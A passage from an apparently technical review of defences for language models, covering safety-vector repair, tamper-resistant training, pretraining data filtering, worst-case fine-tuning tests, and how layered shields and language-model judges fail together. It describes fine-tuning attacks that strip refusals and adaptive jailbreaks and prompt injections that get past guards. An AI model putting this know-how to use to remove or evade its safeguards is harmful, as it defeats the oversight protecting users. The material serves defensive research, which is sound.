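If fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety, the deployer can repeat the safety training or try to add back the change that safety training makes to the weights. The second option relies on task arithmetic, which treats a change in behaviour as a list of changes to individual weights. If θ₀ is a model before safety training and θₛ the same model afterwards, the safety vector is

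Δ = θₛ − θ₀,

and the repaired version of a fine-tuned model θ is

θ_new = θ + βΔ,

where β sets the strength. Suppose safety training raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, and the fine-tuned model has 0.48 in the same place. With β = 1, the repaired weight is 0.54.

The simple version often fails because the vector also contains changes unrelated to safety and may conflict with what the model learned for its task. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. The system learns the vector through a simplified, linear form of fine-tuning that separates safety more cleanly from other skills, then scales the vector to limit the conflict with the task. On a programming model with an unsafe rate of about 80%, the two steps together reduced the rate to 2.9%, while scaling alone left it at 63.7% and linear training alone left it at 80.6%.

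The most informative test started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.0% | Not reported |
| After fine-tuning on code | 27.3% | 60.1% |
| After repair with EnchTable | 5.1% | 59.5% |

The EnchTable repair removed about nine-tenths of the increase in unsafe replies and lowered the programming score by less than a point. SafeLoRA, an older method, reduced unsafe replies to 2.7% in the same test but lowered the programming score by 1.5 points. It also reduced a mathematics model's score from about 60% to 3%, while EnchTable left that score almost unchanged.

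Wu and colleagues report larger improvements for several models that other people had fine-tuned. Some of those models may never have had safety training, so the results show that the vector can add safety, but they don't show how much safety fine-tuning had removed. EnchTable also left more unsafe replies on a Mistral model, where it cut the rate from 64.8% to 15.0%.

The method needs the original model and a safe model with the same architecture, but not the fine-tuner's data. This makes it practical for a company that has adapted a popular open model, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to apply it.

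### Training meant to resist tampering

People who hold the weights can remove a model's trained refusals, and doing so costs far less than training a comparable model. Researchers have therefore tried to make safety training harder to undo. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced an early and influential method, TAR, in 2024. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. It aims to make removing the safeguards almost as expensive as training a new model.

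Results for such methods depend heavily on who runs the attack. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers find that the best methods fail after several hundred. A defence can pass its developer's test because the simulated attacker is too weak or uses poor settings.

TamperBench tests models against a stronger attacker. It applies nine kinds of change to a model and searches for the most damaging settings in 40 trials per attack. A judge scores the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results would overstate the danger, because a model that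 has lost much of its general ability might comply with a request but give useless answers. When the search aimed only for the highest harm score, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models in the main test, including five with special defences, reached a harm score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's general score before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. TAR would therefore make the model much less useful to honest deployers while only modestly hindering misuse.

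Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. The defences did better against a much weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With its settings tuned for this attack, a method called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The weak attack resembles careless fine-tuning on data that contains a few harmful examples, so these methods may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

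Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B reached harm scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them. A defence that holds for a fixed number of training steps may still fail later, since an attacker can keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences erode under further training.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that keeping weights private does not solve this problem, because many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. Researchers have weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and Antonelli and colleagues did the same to a 120-billion-parameter model through a commercial service. But a host, unlike the publisher of a downloaded model, can respond by inspecting the training data, testing the resulting model, running a shield on its output and closing the customer's account.

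### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals only control whether a model uses what it has learned. If the model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gains less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the data before training.

Their filter has two stages, like the cheaper classifier systems for hosted models:

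1. A keyword search looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,500 scientific documents. It passes more than 90% of the training documents immediately.
2. A small classifier reads the documents that contain at least two of the terms and removes those it scores as dangerous.

The complete filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, or 8.4% of those in the main training stage.

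O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless themselves but related to threats. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gave 46% correct, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on another version of the test, which never showed them the options together. The researchers saw no decline in those models' unrelated abilities.

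The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier methods had failed after a few dozen to several hundred steps. Filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, so users are less likely to remove the protection by accident. Circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

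The attack was small in absolute terms. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original training data, and each run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, since the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is much easier for a state laboratory that already employs the experts.

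Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that anyone who can find such a passage can read it without the model, but a capable model could still help by explaining the passage or combining it with others.

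Filtering also suits only some rules. In studies, removing toxic text did not consistently make models safer, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. A publisher could use filtering to keep a model from giving pathogen instructions, but it would do little to prevent harassment.

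It is unclear how well these results apply to the strongest models. The models tested were small and weaker than others of their size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. The data also has to be filtered before training, so a deployer who wants this protection has to choose a model that was trained on filtered data.

### Testing the worst case before release

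Because a misuser can change the weights, tests of the released version are a poor measure of the danger. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it attacked the larger one itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

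Researchers removed an open-weight model's refusals, which barely affected its abilities, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in attacking computer systems. They compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
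|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one, worse on the other three |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio | Similar to o3, and about 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before modification, but below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, as for all the models tested |

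OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either field. They also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, which might also have improved, so the comparison exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added. The limited training data and the model's basic tools made the risk look smaller. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack could achieve more. The weights also remain public while tools and training methods improve, so a test before release can only estimate the worst case at that time.

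The work also contrasts with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The comparison is not controlled, because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a partial reduction leaves a model enough material to learn from and that a publisher has to remove nearly all of the data.

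Comparing a release with existing models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model were allowed to be 3% more dangerous than the last, ten releases would raise the danger by 34%, since 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute risk too. In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues say worst-case fine-tuning tests are necessary before release. They advise developers to repeat the affected tests after any important change in the training data, training methods or tools a model can use.

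### Binding a shield to the weights

If a model could not run without its shield, a publisher could release the weights and still enforce a rule. One proposal is to encrypt the weights and let a secure processor decrypt them only when approved software, including the shield, is running. Tse and colleagues consider encryption and key management on the processor promising in concept, but report that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

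Such a system would help careless fine-tuners, because the processor could reject unapproved changes. Its protection against misusers would last only until someone extracted the decrypted weights from one machine and published them. The model's original publisher would then be in the same position as after an ordinary release. Honest deployers would need particular hardware and would lose the freedom to inspect and adapt the model, which is the reason many of them choose open weights.

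In a partly hosted model, the publisher would release most of the weights but run an essential part on its own computers. It could then check requests, stop replies and cut off abusive users. But the model would not work offline, and the publisher would receive data from every conversation. An attacker could also try to train a replacement for the missing part. A smaller hosted part would cost less to run but would probably be easier to replace.

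A related idea is to concentrate a dangerous ability in a separate module during training and leave that module out of the release. Users could run the rest offline, and there would be no key to steal. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a subject of the company's research.

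*The Open-Weight Paradox* also lists controls on computing, such as verified logs of training runs and limits on unverified ones. These controls might deter a project as large as the one OpenAI simulated, but they would be unlikely to catch a run like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which used two processors for less than a day.

Publishers can already control when they release a model. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through a hosted interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines, which released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, also favours staged releases. While a model is only hosted, its publisher can observe misuse, improve the shield and still decide to keep the weights private.

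## Testing the two approaches against each other and combining them

A deployer deciding whether to use safety training, a shield or both needs to know how much each adds to the same model. The cleanest test compares four versions: one with neither protection, one with only safety training, one with only the shield and one with both. All four get the same prompts under the same rule, and one judge scores every reply. Customers of a hosted model cannot remove its safety training, so they can only compare the model with and without the shield.

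Testers who don't also test the model without a defence may credit the defence with resistance the model already had. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. With no added defence, a standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, so every defence looked nearly perfect on that model.

### What to measure

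The tester should record unsafe replies separately for ordinary prompts and for attacks, along with unnecessary interventions, scores on harmless tasks, delay and compute use. Counting interventions from the shield's log is safer than comparing replies. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts with greedy decoding and found that 6.3% of the replies differed from the originals, because tiny arithmetic differences sometimes changed which of two tokens with almost equal scores was chosen. Comparing replies would count these changes as interventions.

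An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts has a 79% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) therefore gave all attacks of the same type the same number of queries. Even without a jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5% of plain harmful requests when testers could try each one 5 times, and 9% when they could try 80 times.

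The judge should not be the one that trained, guided or calibrated the shield, but an independent judge also makes mistakes. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same text to their language-model judge twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. The judge also declined to score 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second judge classified 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the unscored replies as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences.

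Testers also have to adapt their attacks to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that building robust defences looks deceptively easy when the attacks are fixed, and recommends including human attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3-4B. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Both approaches were vulnerable. The strongest defences against fixed attacks included a filter called PIGuard and a specially trained model, Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

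### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system produces no unsafe reply in n independent trials. The highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

No failures in 3,000 trials therefore support a rate below about 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.16%.

Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent trials. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, two runs of the same attack on the same 100 harmful requests had a correlation of 0.62. If a test has N runs in total, m on each request, and the correlation between runs on the same request is ρ, the test is about as informative as

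N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.62, 30 runs on each of 100 requests are worth about 158 trials, not 3,000. A tester with a limited budget should usually add new requests before repeating old ones.

Comparing two defences takes more data. Distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 prompts per defence for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing both defences on the same prompts can reduce this number, because the tester can then focus on prompts where the outcomes differ. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a defence that queries the model with several slightly misspelled copies of a prompt and takes a vote. Of 300 attack attempts, 43 succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. Such a difference would very rarely arise by chance, although the attack success rate fell only from 74% to 65%.

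The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents. The rules missed about 6% of these actions in two collections but 53% in a third, which came from a field the rules did not cover.

### Direct comparisons

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared a shield called LARA with safety training on two models of 3 billion parameters. LARA has the model write 20 complete replies and returns the one with the highest value of

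r − λc,

where r is a helpfulness score, c a harm score and λ the price of harm. Suppose one reply has r = 5 and c = 4, and another has r = 3 and c = −2. With λ = 0.2 their totals are 4.2 and 3.4, so LARA returns the first. With λ = 0.6 they are 2.6 and 4.2, so it returns the second.

To set λ, the researchers chose a limit for the average harm score and searched for the smallest value that met it, using 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. On Llama-3.2-3B, a limit of −4 required a λ of about 0.6, and a limit of −4.5 required about 17. No value of λ could meet a limit of −5, because LARA can only choose among replies that the model writes. Training does not have this restriction, since it can make new replies likely.

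LARA's trained competitors were Safe-RLHF, SafeDPO and plain supervised fine-tuning. Safe-RLHF applies reinforcement learning with a similar limit on harm, SafeDPO is a variant of DPO, and supervised fine-tuning also produced the model that LARA guards. Safe-RLHF ranked first in both evaluations of the Llama models' replies to 1,024 prompts. When one model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, LARA's replies were more helpful than SafeDPO's and similarly harmless. When GPT-4o-mini scored both qualities, LARA and SafeDPO were about equal, and changing λ made almost no difference.

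GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across the methods, compared with 0.13 for the two separate models. It apparently gave each reply something close to a single overall grade, so Chittepu and colleagues prefer the separate models. However, those models resemble the pair of scorers that LARA uses to select replies, and the scorers' training data, the calibration prompts and the test prompts all came from the same dataset. This overlap could partly explain LARA's favourable result. LARA also needs 20 drafts for every reply it returns, and this extra computation continues for as long as the system runs.

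Wu and colleagues compared EnchTable, their method for restoring safety by editing the weights, with two shields and with DPO. They applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter programming model, which fine-tuning had left with little safety. One of the two shields, Self-Reminder, fits the term only loosely, since it just adds a fixed safety instruction to the prompt.

| Method | Unsafe replies | Programming score |
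|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 80% or 63% | 67% |
| SafeDecoding | 50% | 53% |
| Self-Reminder | 28% | 43% |
| DPO on all weights | 26% | 60% |
| DPO on a small set of added weights | 53% | 65% |
| EnchTable | 5% | 65% |

The paper gives two rates of unsafe replies for the unprotected model, 80% in its main results and 63% beside the results for the shields. SafeDecoding removed 38% or 21% of the unsafe replies, depending on which baseline is used. EnchTable's advantage is too large for this discrepancy to explain, and its edit took under seven minutes, compared with five hours for full DPO. But the shields it beat are weak. SafeDecoding changes only the first few tokens, and neither shield checks the finished reply. One judge model scored every method, and the evaluation did not count refusals of harmless questions.

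Luo and Han tested stronger shields but did not compare them with a trained alternative. They tested 15 defences that check or change the prompt, or check the reply. The best single defence, a guard model that reads prompts, reduced attack success by 80% on average. Using two guards on the prompt and two on the reply reduced it by 95%, but also lowered the quality score of ordinary answers by 8% and added about half a second per reply. The reduction was similar on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the guards also rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts designed to sound dangerous. Luo and Han selected attacks that worked well on unprotected models, so attacks aimed at the guards might succeed more often.

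These studies don't compare strong training with a strong shield on a leading model, which is the most important comparison. Luo and Han excluded the leading hosted models because attacks almost never succeeded against them in pilot runs. A useful test on such models needs far more attempts or more skilled attackers. Anthropic's first classifiers, which cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, had a more demanding test, but it measured only what a shield added to a model that already had safety training.

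### Whether two defences fail together

Most deployers who can use both approaches will do so. Suppose training misses 10% of harmful requests and a shield misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the two together miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If every request that the shield misses is also one that training misses, they miss 5%. In general, for miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, the joint rate is

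p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where φ is the correlation between the failures. In this example, φ = 0.1 gives a joint rate of 1.2%, and φ = 0.43 gives 3.3%.

A tester can measure the joint rate by running the shield on the harmful replies that got past the training. For example, Zhou and colleagues' shield reduced successful HarmBench requests from 63 to 1, which suggests it missed about 1.6% of the training's failures on that collection.

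The argument for layering defences, set out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), usually assumes that they fail almost independently. If failures were fully independent, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. Experience with ordinary software gives reason to doubt this assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A recent study found the same pattern in code written by 12 AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

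Yang measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

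The two judges failed together almost five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, while the patterns and the judge failed together about as often as expected by chance. Yang found no clear benefit from pairing judges made by different companies. Improving one check could also add nothing to the combination. Extra patterns for cloud systems reduced the pattern set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

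Yang's sample was too small to show that patterns and judges fail independently, and no attacker adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. A model's trained refusals and a language-model judge are probably more like the pair of judges, because both learned from examples what harm looks like. A deployer will therefore gain most from a shield that works differently from the trained model, such as access control or a formal rule. If the shield has to be a judge, it should at least be trained on different data from the model.

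Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers and added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training. One attack succeeded 74% of the time against the model alone and 3% of the time against a guard model that classifies prompts and replies. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the same guard 19% of the time.

Because the guard provided nearly all the protection, the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. Separate tests of each had suggested that attacks would defeat all six for 47% of requests. When attackers targeted the six combined, they succeeded for 57% of requests, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone.

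Much of the overlap between these safeguards arose because some harmful answers are easy to get from the model regardless of the safeguards around it. This explained 71% of the correlation between the safeguards other than the guard, and 34% on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily.

The assembled system also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests predicted. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards change the model's input and so affect how the model and the remaining checks respond. A deployer therefore has to measure both attack success and false refusals on the complete system, since multiplying the results of separate tests can give misleading estimates of both.

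### Training a shield's decisions into the weights

A deployer may want a shield's behaviour without its running cost, or in copies where users control decoding. One way to get it is distillation, with the model as the student and the shielded system as its teacher. A version that suits safety works as follows:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt.
2. At each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the same prefix.
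3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at each token. In the three-word example, this divergence starts at about 0.14 if the teacher uses controlled decoding with λ = 2. If the teacher uses a mask that blocks "Sure", the divergence is infinite, because the teacher gives zero probability to a token that the student may still choose. The developer then has to soften the mask or use another measure, and in either case the student's weights cannot reproduce the mask's guarantee.

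*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a simpler teacher, a copy of the same model with safety instructions in its prompt. The researchers choose the instructions by measuring how often each set changes the teacher's behaviour. Across three models and three sets of instructions, the sets that changed the teacher's behaviour more often led to less harmful students, with no matching rise in needless refusals.

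According to *EOPSA* (2026), the method can fail in two ways. Once the student has started a harmful answer, the teacher must continue from the same harmful text, and its guidance breaks down. The instructions also change the teacher's style, which means much of the training concerns wording unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* therefore trains selectively.

Choosing which tokens to train on can also introduce risk. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains only on tokens that matter for safety. When the researchers chose those tokens from the starting model's own replies, most were line breaks, and the success rate of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 1% to 75%. The choices improved with longer samples, which included the model's explanation for refusing.

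Leaving a shield on during training does not by itself teach the model to avoid the text the shield blocks. *Guardian* (2025) similarly argues that, in reinforcement learning, correcting an agent's actions is not enough for stable learning unless the agent's estimates of future reward are protected too. If a shield removes harmful text before the reward model scores the reply, the language model receives no penalty for favouring that text. The developer should therefore test the trained model with the shield off.

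A student also tends to learn the teacher's mistakes, and the same shield will not catch them. Distillation can replace a shield where none can run, but a deployer who wants a second safeguard needs a different shield.

### Choosing an arrangement

The protections available to a deployer depend on whether it controls the weights, the decoder or both. A deployer that can use either approach has more reason to choose a shield if its rules change often. Zhou and colleagues keep their rules and thresholds in configuration files, so a deployer can revise them without retraining and can replace the model they apply to.

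The cost of a false stop determines how strict a judge should be. Let q be the probability that a reply is harmful, L the loss if a harmful reply gets through and C the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is worthwhile when qL > (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (C + L).

If a harmful reply costs $99 and a false stop costs $1, the shield should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. If a false stop costs $33 instead, the threshold rises to 25%. These thresholds require a judge whose probabilities match observed frequencies.

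In the table below, "deployer" includes a provider that serves its own model. A deployer whose rule has both a formal part and a vague part can combine two rows.

| Who holds the weights | Who runs decoding | Is the rule formal? | Cost of a false stop | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Deployer | Yes | Low | A mask with a proven guarantee, and a fixed refusal as the fallback |
| Deployer | Deployer | Yes | High | The same mask, on a model trained to give useful replies within the rule |
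| Deployer | Deployer | No | Low | Safety training and a streaming classifier with a low threshold |
| Deployer | Deployer | No | High | Training for safe partial answers, and a classifier with a higher threshold that passes doubtful cases to a weaker model or a person |
| Outside provider | Outside provider | Yes | Low or high | Ordinary software that checks each reply or action before release, with a retry if a false stop is costly |
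| Outside provider | Outside provider | No | Low | The provider's safety training, and an independent judge that blocks suspicious replies |
| Outside provider | Outside provider | No | High | The same, but the judge sends suspicious replies to a person |
| Users | Users | Yes or no | Low or high | Safety training, dangerous knowledge left out of the training data, and a worst-case test before release; an optional shield for honest users |
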